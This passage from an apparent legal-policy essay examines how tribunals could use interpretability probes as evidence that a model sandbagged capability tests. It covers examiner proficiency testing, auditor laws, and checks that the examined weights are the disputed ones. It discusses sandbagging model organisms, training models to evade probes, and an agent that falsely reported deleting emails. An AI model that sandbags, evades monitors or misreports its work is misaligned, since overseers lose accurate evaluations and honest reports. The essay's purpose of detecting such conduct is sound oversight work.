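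But a two-year approval of sparse autoencoders in April 2024 would still have been in force after the negative results of March 2025 and February 2026, so the regulator would need the power to withdraw approval early. More seriously, a probe that worked on last year's models may have a very different error rate on M, whereas human DNA works the same way from one suspect to the next. A developer who knew exactly which probe the regulator would use could also train its model until the probe stopped reacting.

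The third option is to drop general acceptance and look at measured performance, which can be a stricter test, as a Maryland firearms case shows. In *Abruquah v. State*, the trial judge found that scientists still generally accepted matching bullets to a gun, but limited how confidently the expert could speak. The state's Supreme Court then assessed the method under a list of factors that included its error rate. According to Criminal Legal News, the court held that the method was not reliable enough for an examiner to identify a specific gun without qualification.

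New methods can also fare better when courts judge them by measured performance, because nobody has to wait for a consensus. M's regulator could offer the probe's false-positive rate on M's honest failures and the results of proficiency tests for its analysts. A developer relying on a clean reading would have no comparable miss rate to offer.

Experts would still have to agree that the test questions were similar enough to the disputed ones, so this rule also depends on acceptance. But the question is narrower, and statisticians could help answer it without a theory of what M's activations mean. I think this is the best of the three rules for M, particularly if the regulator fixes the version of its probe before using it. However, a Californian trial judge can't simply adopt it. Under general acceptance, the judge should ask whether experts accept this use of the technique as well as the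 technique itself, and the reading on M would then probably fail.

### What happens to old findings?

When a method is discredited, courts have to decide how to treat earlier cases that relied on it. A jury convicted Gary Ward of murder in 1993 after a prosecutor said that bullets from the victim and cartridges from Ward's car "came from the same box". Meredith (2015), in *Gary Ward v. State of Maryland*, held that later studies of bullet lead could count as newly discovered evidence, even though they did not exist at the time of the trial. The appeals court told the lower court to reconsider whether Ward should have a new trial.

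Meredith's survey of other states shows that courts responded differently to the same new science on bullet lead. New Jersey ordered a new trial in one case. Florida accepted an FBI letter about faulty testimony as new evidence but refused relief because the letter would probably not have produced an acquittal. Minnesota required clear and convincing proof of innocence, which the bullet lead studies could not supply.

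Blaming the original lawyers is harder. Maryland's highest court had ordered a new trial for James Kulbicki because his lawyers failed to use a 1991 report that hinted at the method's weakness. The US Supreme Court reversed in October 2015 and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Maryland v. Kulbicki*, held that courts may not judge a lawyer's work by scientific advances made after the trial. Meredith had relied on the Maryland ruling when assessing how much the bullet evidence mattered, so that part of the *Ward* opinion is now weaker.

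Suppose a regulator found M's developer in breach because the other evidence made sandbagging 25% likely and the probe raised this to 63%. If researchers later proved that the probe had reacted only to the subject of the questions, the likelihood would return to 25%, too low to uphold the finding on the balance of probabilities. The finding could still stand if company emails and other evidence had already made sandbagging 60% likely. Under a rule like Minnesota's, the developer would have to prove that M had not sandbagged, and current methods can hardly ever prove that.

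If researchers had only replaced the probe with a better one, the regulator could run the new one on M, as long as someone had kept the weights and the test questions. The regulator would also need to know which findings to revisit. In 2005 the FBI wrote to about 300 laboratories and agencies about bullet lead. Two years later, after journalists and the Innocence Project, a legal organisation, had investigated individual cases, the FBI conceded that its messages had not been clear enough or reached the right people. It then had to ask prosecutors for the trial transcripts. A regulator that recorded the method and version behind each finding could avoid most of these problems.

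Evidence that is later discredited may also have helped a developer. If M was cleared because the probe found no sandbagging, and the probe later proved unable to detect it, a regulator could open a new investigation, but a prosecutor usually could not try the developer again after an acquittal.

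## Who should examine a model's internals, and how would their error rate be measured?

The regulator's analysts built their probe for the case against M, and any specialists the developer hires would also be working for one side. A tribunal could appoint someone else, but it couldn't tell from a researcher's publications on probes how often she reaches the wrong conclusion about a model. Crime laboratories and weapons inspectors have a similar problem, and they deal with it by testing examiners on cases where someone already knows the answer.

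An examiner's error rate differs from her probe's because she does more than report its scores. She chooses the layer, the threshold and the controls, considers whether a bug or a refusal explains the scores, and writes a conclusion about the model. She can misuse a good probe, and she may notice that a bad one is reacting to the wrong thing. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group that advised the US president, called for studies that measure forensic examiners' errors. A law article, *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, gives the basic reason for such studies, which is that nobody can quantify the value of forensic evidence without knowing how often the process gives a wrong answer.

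### What accreditation covers

Accreditation means that an outside body has checked a laboratory's competence at particular tasks. The usual standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers organisations that run proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse prepared samples and are graded on their answers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, uses both. Its *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory usually needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation to analyse samples for the OPCW, and that the OPCW runs its test schemes under ISO/IEC 17043.

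The value of accreditation depends on which tasks it covers. An accreditation body could check that an interpretability laboratory records activations correctly, tracks its software versions and gets the same numbers when it repeats a run. It could hardly accredit the laboratory for detecting sandbagging, since nobody has validated a method for that. Bullet-lead analysis had the same gap, because accreditation for measuring antimony would not have helped a jury determine where a bullet came from.

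An accreditation body also needs a written standard to check the work against, and interpretability has none. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME rules, which specify the minimum a researcher must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. A modest first standard for probes could similarly require examiners to report the training texts, the layer, the rule for setting the threshold and every analysis they tried.

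### Tests that the examiner doesn't know about

Proficiency tests are normally open, so the people taking them know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that this was true in every American crime laboratory. An analyst who knows she is taking a test may work more carefully than usual, which is the regulator's worry about M in reverse. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* adds that an open test can't show how well the whole system performs.

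Houston's forensic laboratory began slipping mock cases into its toxicology section's ordinary work in September 2015, and into firearms and controlled substances by December. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme after it had spread to six sections, including fingerprints and digital evidence. The laboratory's quality division makes the samples and knows the correct answers. Before starting in each section, the laboratory studied how real evidence arrived there so that the mock cases would look the same. The programme supplements the annual open tests that accreditation requires.

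Some of the mock cases have to contain nothing to find. Of the 317 blind blood-alcohol cases that the laboratory submitted between September 2015 and July 2018, 89 were negative. Without these, an analyst who reported alcohol in every sample would have scored well.

The firearms results show how hard it is to summarise an examiner's performance in one number. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases in which examiners made 570 determinations, such as whether the same gun had fired two bullets. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" 40.3% of the time when the true answer was a definite yes or no. Their error rate on those comparisons is therefore zero if "inconclusive" is acceptable and about 40% if it counts as a failure to give the right answer, so a court needs both figures. Neuman and colleagues point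 to the quality of some of the evidence, and an honest examiner should say so when a bullet is too damaged to compare.

Houston also introduced blind verification for firearms examinations, in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing the first one's findings. An interpretability laboratory could do the same immediately. A second examiner who knows that the first found sandbagging will more easily see it in an ambiguous circuit.

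### How the OPCW chooses its laboratories

The OPCW sends samples to laboratories it has designated in advance. To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited for analysing chemical warfare agents, have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (OPCW, 2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them under temporary suspension. The countries include China, Iran, Russia and the United States, so an accused government can't easily dismiss the whole network as run by its enemies.

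Different laboratories make the test, take it and help to grade it. In the 58th round, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the answers. Participants had to identify seven chemicals in the samples. Of the 25 regular participants, the OPCW gave twelve an A for identifying all seven with enough supporting data, eight a B for identifying six, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data didn't sufficiently support any of them.

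The rules penalize false positives much more heavily than misses. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory loses one point for missing a chemical, but fails the whole test if it reports a single chemical that isn't there and couldn't have formed in the sample. Laboratories have 15 days and must base each identification on at least two analytical techniques that agree. After any error, a laboratory must explain the cause and what it has done about it before entering another round.

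A designated laboratory that performs poorly may be suspended or lose its designation, and in both cases the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998) defined poor performance as a C, a D, an outright failure, a second B within three tests, or a mistake on the control samples that the OPCW sent along with real ones. To return after poor results, a laboratory had to succeed in three consecutive tests.

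Those control samples partly make up for the weakness of an open test. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from a US laboratory, explains that participants in the official tests of the time knew which container was the blank. In real cases, analysts received the authentic sample, a control and a blank in three unidentified containers, so they knew the case was real but not which container held the authentic sample.

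The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the inspection site. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample, so it can check the result itself. The OPCW's director-general chooses the laboratories, and the OPCW doesn't publicly disclose which ones worked on a case.

Splitting a sample would be easy with M because every copy of its weights is identical, although each extra copy is another that somebody could steal. The value of a second laboratory depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly accuses one honest model in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will accuse the same honest model about once in a hundred cases. But if both use a probe that reacts to the subject of weapons, they will usually be wrong together, and the figure will stay close to one in ten. The OPCW's demand for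 two techniques would therefore be worth copying as well. A tribunal could ask, for example, for a probe reading and an experiment in which removing a direction raises M's score, each based on different training texts.

### A proficiency test for model examiners

Researchers already have an early version of such a test. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams searched a model for a hidden objective they had not been told about. Cooney and colleagues describe a general version in which a red team builds models with hidden behaviour and a blue team tries to identify them while keeping false alarms acceptably low. Compliance disputes most need the false alarm rate, which is how often a team would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none. A game with a single model that does have hidden behaviour can show that a team is able to find something, but it can't measure that rate.

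A test for examiners of M would need many models. The preparers would plant sandbagging in some and confirm that those models sandbag, since planting it can fail. AISI dropped one variant of its model organisms because it didn't lie consistently enough. The honest models would also have to score badly, for the reasons M's developer might give. Some would lack the ability, some would refuse certain questions, and some would come with results from faulty test software. A few should have been trained on a lot of text about sandbagging without learning to sandbag.

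All of the models, honest or not, should go through a similar amount of extra training. Otherwise an examiner could pass by noticing which ones were recently altered. The preparers should also avoid starting from a model whose original weights are public, because an examiner could subtract one set of weights from the other to see what had changed, which she could not do with M.

The preparers would label each model with a code and vary the share of sandbagging models from round to round, so that the examiner could not work out the last few answers by counting. The examiner would get the weights, the test transcripts and a deadline, with the same access she would have in a real dispute. She would answer "sandbagging", "no sandbagging found" or "inconclusive" for each model and submit the data behind each answer. A second laboratory would grade the reports without knowing who wrote them.

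The results belong in a table with all three answers. The figures here are invented.

| Examiner's answer | 300 models that sandbag | 300 models that don't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| Inconclusive | 90 | 45 | 2 |
| No sandbagging found | 60 | 252 | 0.24 |

This examiner says "inconclusive" twice as often about models that sandbag as about models that don't, so even that answer is slight evidence against M. Leaving out the inconclusive cases would hide this and reward an examiner who answered only the easy ones. Her finding of "no sandbagging" favours the developer by about four to one, which is useful support but far from proof that M wasn't sandbagging.

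Blind tests in ordinary casework would be harder to arrange for model examiners than they were in Houston. A crime laboratory handles a steady stream of similar evidence, while a model examiner might see a handful of disputes a year and recognise M from the news. A tribunal could instead adapt the OPCW's three-container method and send each laboratory M, a version of M trained to sandbag, and an honest model, all under code names. The honest model would be hard to supply. Inspectors can fill a container with something they know is clean, but nobody has a copy of M that is known to be honest, because M's honesty is in dispute. The tribunal would have to use a different model of similar size, and a good examiner might distinguish it from the other two after a few questions.

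### How many models would the test need?

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. The calculation for a probe's false alarms applies to an examiner too. If she makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the upper bound $p$ on her error rate, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good for large $n$ and slightly too high for small ones.

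| Independent trials | Upper bound after no errors | Upper bound after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 32% |
| 51 | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An examiner who caught all 13 of AISI's model organisms might still miss a fifth of such models. Showing that the miss rate is below about 1% would take 300 error-free trials on models that have the problem being tested for. Showing the same for the false alarm rate would take another 300 error-free trials on models without it.

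The examiner in the invented table made three false accusations in 300, a rate of 1%, but the upper bound on her true rate is about 2.6%. Using the upper bound would cut her likelihood ratio for "sandbagging" from 50 to about 20, so a tribunal should ask for the bound as well as the estimate.

The trials also have to be independent. Houston's examiners had no unsatisfactory results in 570 determinations from 51 cases. If each determination were independent, the upper bound on their error rate would be about 0.5%, but an examiner who misjudges one bullet in a case may well misjudge the next. If each case counts once, the bound is 5.7%.

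Three hundred models built in the same way would have the same defect. Suppose the preparers make ten models from each of 30 recipes, and an examiner's results on any two models from the same recipe have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (10-1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$, which leaves about 55 effective trials and a bound of roughly 5%. Adding recipes would help much more than adding models per recipe. Three hundred questions put to a single model count as one trial, because the examiner reaches one conclusion about that model.

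Measuring an examiner's error rate could take a long time. At 15 days per model, the OPCW's time limit for a test, one team would need more than twelve years to examine 300 honest models one after another. A fixed probe could process them far faster, but the test would then measure the probe's error rate and leave out the examiner's judgement.

If 25 laboratories shared the work and examined 12 honest models each, they would produce 300 trials in one round. The result would be an average for the group, however, which could conceal a poor laboratory. If one laboratory wrongly accused a fifth of honest models and the other 24 never did, the expected total would be 2.4 errors, or 0.8%. That is a low rate, but it would not apply if M's case went to the inaccurate laboratory. A court can use the shared test to judge whether the method works in competent hands. A shorter test, repeated every year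 as the OPCW does, can then identify laboratories that perform well below the rest, though it can't certify that any one of them has an error rate of 1% or less.

### Would planted sandbagging resemble the real thing?

The main objection to this approach is that the test uses models deliberately made to sandbag, and no one knows whether planted sandbagging forms in a model the way uninstructed sandbagging would. When Houston's quality division prepares a mock firearms case, by contrast, somebody fires a real gun, and the marks on the bullet form in the ordinary way. Researchers still lack real examples of uninstructed sandbagging for comparison, and training may not even give a model organism the beliefs its makers intended.

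A red team could make the planted behaviour as hard to find as possible, for example by training its models against the examiners' own probes until the probes no longer detected it. AISI didn't train its model organisms this way but calls it an important next step. An examiner who still succeeded would have shown that she can find concealed behaviour, which is closer to what the regulator alleges about M, though her methods might still fail on behaviour that arose in some other way.

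The preparers could also vary how they plant the behaviour, for example by using imitation in some models and rewards for low scores in others. They could keep some methods secret until the test. If the examiner's error rate were about the same for every method, including the secret ones, a tribunal would have some reason to expect a similar rate for M. If it ranged from 2% to 60%, nobody could tell where in that range the rate for M would fall, and an average would be misleading.

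The objection applies less to an examiner's false-accusation rate, which is therefore easier to believe than her miss rate. Models that fail because they lack an ability are common, so the preparers wouldn't need to create them artificially. They would still have to be confident that these models weren't sandbagging on their own, so they could choose small models that had never had a chance to learn the material.

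A poor result is also informative. An examiner who repeatedly accuses honest models of sandbagging shouldn't testify against M, even if real sandbagging looks different from the planted cases. Missing the planted cases counts less against her, given the doubts about what model organisms believe, but a developer couldn't then rely much on her failure to find sandbagging in M.

### What Illinois and California ask of auditors

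Two American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and one of them, Illinois, is the first state to require audits of the largest developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that such a developer must hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which do not yet exist for probes or circuits.

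Illinois will require developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor checking safety paperwork might not need the model's weights, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to provide them. The audit reports may also be hard to obtain. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted versions, although the developer must keep each report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

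California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, comes closer to the OPCW's system because the state will designate the auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The organizations may accept payment from those companies at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

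Neither SB 813 nor the law firms' accounts of the Illinois law mention interpretability, and neither state appears to require auditors to pass a test with known answers. An auditor could meet the published requirements in both states without ever having examined a model's activations. California's agency could change this for its own auditors, because it has not yet written the criteria and must consult AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could ask applicants who want to testify about a model's internals to submit blind test results. SB 813 already requires the agency to prepare procedures for suspending an auditor whose conduct casts reasonable doubt on its competence, and repeated false findings of deception would be a strong reason for suspension.

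## How is the examined model shown to be the model in dispute?

However good her test record, an examiner can report only on the weights she is given. In M's case, three models have to be the same: the one given the dangerous-capability test, the one the developer released, and the one whose activations the regulator's analysts recorded. If the developer tested an early version, released a later one and handed over a third, even an accurate probe reading would describe a model that is not in dispute.

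### What a name leaves open

A shared name does little to show that the examined model is the model in dispute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can sell access to one model but run a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Even honest companies may run the same model differently. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that companies serving the same open model choose their own sampling settings, hidden instructions and software, usually without documenting them.

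Only some of these differences affect the activations, which depend on the weights, the text the model processes and, slightly, how the hardware does arithmetic.

| What differs | Does it change the activations if the visible conversation stays the same? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by any amount. |
| Fine-tuned add-on (a small set of extra weights) | Yes. It works like a change to the weights. |
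| Numerical precision | Yes, usually slightly. |
| System prompt (standing instructions that users may not see) | Yes, because the model reads it too. |
| Tools | Yes, because the model reads their descriptions and results. |
| Sampling settings | No. They affect which words enter the conversation. |
| Serving software and hardware | Slightly, through rounding. A bug can do more. |

A bug can also lower a model's test score without changing its activations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the system from picking the most likely words, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. If M's test software had a bug like this, M's developer could prove it by running the transcript through M again to get M's score for every possible next word. If the correct answer repeatedly scored highest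 and the system picked something else, the software caused the failure.

### Recomputing the activations

Developers rarely store activations because there are so many of them. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 262{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

for every token. A test of a million tokens would fill about 262 gigabytes, compared with roughly four megabytes for the text. A developer could afford that for one important test, but hardly for everyday use by the public.

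M's analysts repeated the test and recorded activations from M's new answers. An examiner studying the original test instead feeds its prompts and M's original answers through the weights as one text and records the activations at every token. M generates no text during this replay, so the sampling settings don't affect the activations.

A faithful replay needs all of M's input and output in the original order, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and results, any written reasoning that users didn't see, and the markers between turns. The developer should save the tokens as well as the text, since the same sentence can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Omissions can change the result. If the original system prompt said that M was taking a safety test and the saved transcript leaves this out, the replay can't show how that statement affected M's behavior.

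### Why the same input gives different numbers

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of an addition can change its total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number that BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the same three numbers in two orders gives

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078, \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1.$$

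In the first sum, the two small numbers together add up to more than half the gap, so the computer rounds up. In the second, each is too small to change the total by itself.

A model performs an enormous number of such additions, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that this last factor often causes the variation users see. Karvonen and colleagues report that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model and got 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring word.

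Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and number of simultaneous requests to measure the effect on test scores. On a 30-question competition maths test, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three questions. On a set of 500 problems, it was about one point. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition test.

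A repeat of M's test could therefore give a different score even if nobody had changed M. A replay is more stable because the text is fixed, so a rounding error can't lead M to write different reasoning. Replays still differ slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a model's word probabilities vary between runs even when its text doesn't. If replays on several chips never move a probe score by more than 0.02, these differences would matter only for answers within 0.02 of the threshold, and the expert can report how many there are.

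A replay needs more caution if M is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and other requests on the server can affect which ones. The replay may therefore use parts of M that the original test didn't.

When Karvonen and colleagues ran one mixture-of-experts model on a different software package, without deliberately altering the model, the results differed from the reference about as much as when they stored some of the model's numbers at lower precision. They left that package out of their main results for this model. A tribunal would have to decide whether such a difference is noise or means that the examined model is not the one in dispute.

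Engineers can remove much of the variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of chip for one major type of calculation. If two experts both used such software, their results would agree more closely, but they might not match the original test if M's developer ran it on ordinary software.

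### Reading M's words through another model

If the regulator's analysts ran M's transcripts through a second, open model and probed that, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini's in the AgentDecept benchmark, the result would not be internal evidence about M. Call the transcript $x$ and the second model's activations $g(x)$. They depend only on $x$ and on the second model's weights, so once a tribunal has the transcript, their likelihood ratio is 1:

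$$\frac{P(g(x) \mid x,\ \text{M sandbagged})}{P(g(x) \mid x,\ \text{M did not})} = 1.$$

M's own activations for this transcript are also computed from the text and a set of weights, but those weights are M's, and the dispute is about what they do.

The second model can still help people read the transcript. In one AgentDecept run, an agent reported deleting a user's emails, although it had used up its quota and deleted none. A probe that flagged this report would direct a human to the relevant part of the record. That part of the record is behavioural evidence, so the benchmark's paper presents its probes as an aid to "behavioral auditing".

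A quantized copy or an earlier version of M is a closer substitute. To rely on one, analysts would have to show that the probe gives nearly the same scores on it as on M, which requires access to M's weights at least once.

The opposite mistake is to run another model's text through M. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could write any text, run the right model over it, and supply activations that match perfectly. A replay therefore shows how M processes a transcript, but proving that M wrote it requires separate evidence.

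### Hashes, logs and secure hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the examiner's weights equals a hash recorded on the day of the test, she has the same file that was hashed that day. This doesn't prove that the developer used the file in the test. Hashes can also differ when the weights are identical, because saving the weights in another format changes the hash.

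A signed log addresses part of this problem. The test system records each event $e_n$ with a hash that also covers the previous one,

$$c_n = \text{hash}(c_{n-1}, e_n),$$

and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash. The developer holds the key and could do exactly that, so an outside body should receive the latest hash at regular intervals.

Even an unaltered log contains only what its designers chose to record. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* describes choices such as whether to record the model version or only the service, and whether to keep every request or one in a hundred. A sampled log may be useless for proving what M answered to question 47, even if it is good enough for engineers.

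Secure hardware can show which weights were used in a run. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can hash the software and weights loaded into it and sign the result with a key from the manufacturer. If it also signs each answer, an outsider can check which weights file produced the answer without seeing the weights. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer, and the developer has to set this up before the test. Cai and colleagues consider the approach promising but dependent on companies adopting it.

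Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip, because they let a company prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran a certain computation. They are far too slow for practical use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 13 minutes to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, after more than 16 minutes of preparation. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

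### Checking whether the model wrote the text

Karvonen and colleagues developed a cheaper check for an examiner who has the weights and the random seed, the number that fixes a system's random choices. Many systems add a random number $g$ to each word's score $\ell$, scaled by the temperature $T$, and pick the word with the highest total. The examiner repeats this at every position and compares her choice $v$ with the recorded word $c$:

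$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c).$$

The result is zero when the words are the same and grows with the size of the disagreement. In honest runs, over 98% of words matched. Within 300 tokens, the method separated a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, even with false positives limited to 1%. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

The same researchers got equally good results from two tokens by having the system save a compressed fingerprint of the activations as it generated text. The fingerprint contains too little information to run M's probe on, but an examiner could use it to check that her replay matches the original run. The developer would have to save it during the test.

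These experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters and deliberately varied precision, temperature, seed and sampling. They did not test a fine-tuned copy, which is the substitution M's regulator should fear most. A developer could train M briefly to remove the suspicious pattern and hand over the altered copy.

### Testing a service from outside

The regulator may also want to know whether the public service called M runs the same weights the regulator received. Asking the service gives almost no evidence of this. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name only their family and maker, and answered questions about their size or precision reliably less than 5% of the time. Programs that tried to recognise quantized models by their writing did no better than guessing. A company could also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

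Model substitution does seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 access points that three such resellers sold as well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. The researchers also found 187 academic papers that had used resellers of this kind, so some published findings about a named model may describe another one. They warn that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that an access point that passes once may not be serving the same model a month later.

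TokenRhythm tested a stricter method of its own, for an auditor who has the claimed model's weights but sees only the service's text. She runs the model over each answer and calculates how surprising the words are. If $s_t$ is the surprise at word $t$, $H_t$ the surprise the model itself would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the answer's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

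She adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the scores centre on zero, which corrects for most legitimate differences in settings. Then she counts the answers that still score above 3.

With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the main substitutes. But the new method failed in one case that bears directly on M, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and answering ordinary requests. It never detected the substitution when a tenth of the answers were replaced, and detected it only 7% of the time when a quarter were. Replacing every answer might be easier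 to detect, but TokenRhythm didn't test that.

### Authentication in American courts

Before an American federal court considers the weights or the test log, the regulator has to authenticate them. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who knows the item can be enough, as can evidence that a "process or system" produces an accurate result.

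An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed the rule's "process or system" route. Only two of the parties offering evidence had used it. Thirteen opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as an alternative. Some courts had also asked for proof of accuracy when the question was only authenticity. One court held that data about a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

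Rule 902 lets a party replace some live witnesses with written certificates. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as M's test log. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, such as the examiner's copy of the weights, and JD Supra notes that the copy's hash must match the original's. That certificate would prove the copy is accurate, but an engineer who ran the test would probably still have to testify that the original was the file she used.

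The regulator should easily pass this undemanding test with its expert's testimony and a matching hash, even if the developer insists that the expert is mistaken about the version. The judge could still exclude the probe reading under Rule 702, since an expert who examined the wrong weights has no relevant data.

The regulator also has to keep the evidence from being lost. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court impose remedies on a party that loses electronic information it should have kept. The most severe remedies, such as telling the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, require that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A broad preservation request may later be narrowed. ComplexDiscovery notes that in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the parties negotiated a narrower arrangement to replace a sweeping preservation order. M's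 regulator would do better to name the weights file, transcripts and settings it needs.

### Europe's postponed logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the requirement will take effect later than planned. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to keep them for at least six months.

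These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

They would help little with M even then. They apply to high-risk systems, so they wouldn't cover a developer's own tests of a general-purpose model before release. The logs also record events. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current approaches typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. A version number helps an examiner ask for the right weights, but Article 12's list of purposes doesn't oblige anyone to keep them. A dispute could also easily begin after six months.

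### A custody record for M

A custody record lists who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Entry | If this entry were missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer hashes M's weights, add-ons and software before the test and sends the hashes to an outside body. | **The worst break.** Only the developer's word would connect any file to the test. |
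| 1–3 March | The test system saves every token M reads or writes, the seed, the settings and the chip type. The outside body receives a copy of the signed log. | **Almost as bad.** The developer could rewrite the transcript, and an incomplete one would spoil the replay. |
| 20 March | The developer releases M and records that the released weights have the same hash. | The regulator could prove something about the tested model but not about the released one. |
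| 10 June | The regulator orders the developer to keep the weights. | If the developer deleted the only copy, nobody could record new activations. The tribunal might draw an inference from the deletion. |
| 2 July | One person from each side watches the copying and checks the hash. | Repairable. They can make another copy. |
| 15 July | The examiner replays the transcript on two types of chip and checks the recorded words against the seed. | Repairable. She can run it again. |
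| 20 July | She saves the activations, the probe and its threshold, with a hash of each. | Partly repairable. The developer could suspect her of changing the threshold later. |
| 5 November | The regulator presents the certificates at the hearing. The outside body keeps the weights until all appeals end. | Repairable before the hearing. Losing the weights later would prevent a re-examination with better methods. |

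If the first hash is missing but the outside body has the original log, the examiner can partly make up for the gap by using the seed to check whether the developer's file would have produced the recorded answers. A 98% match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of words match even after small changes to a model's settings. She would also need to know how closely the true M matches itself on different hardware, and how closely a slightly retrained M matches it.

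A perfect match is weak evidence if the developer also supplied the log, and did so only after the dispute began. The developer could have retrained M, run the test again and handed over the new weights with the new transcript.

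## Can an AI system serve as the expert examiner?

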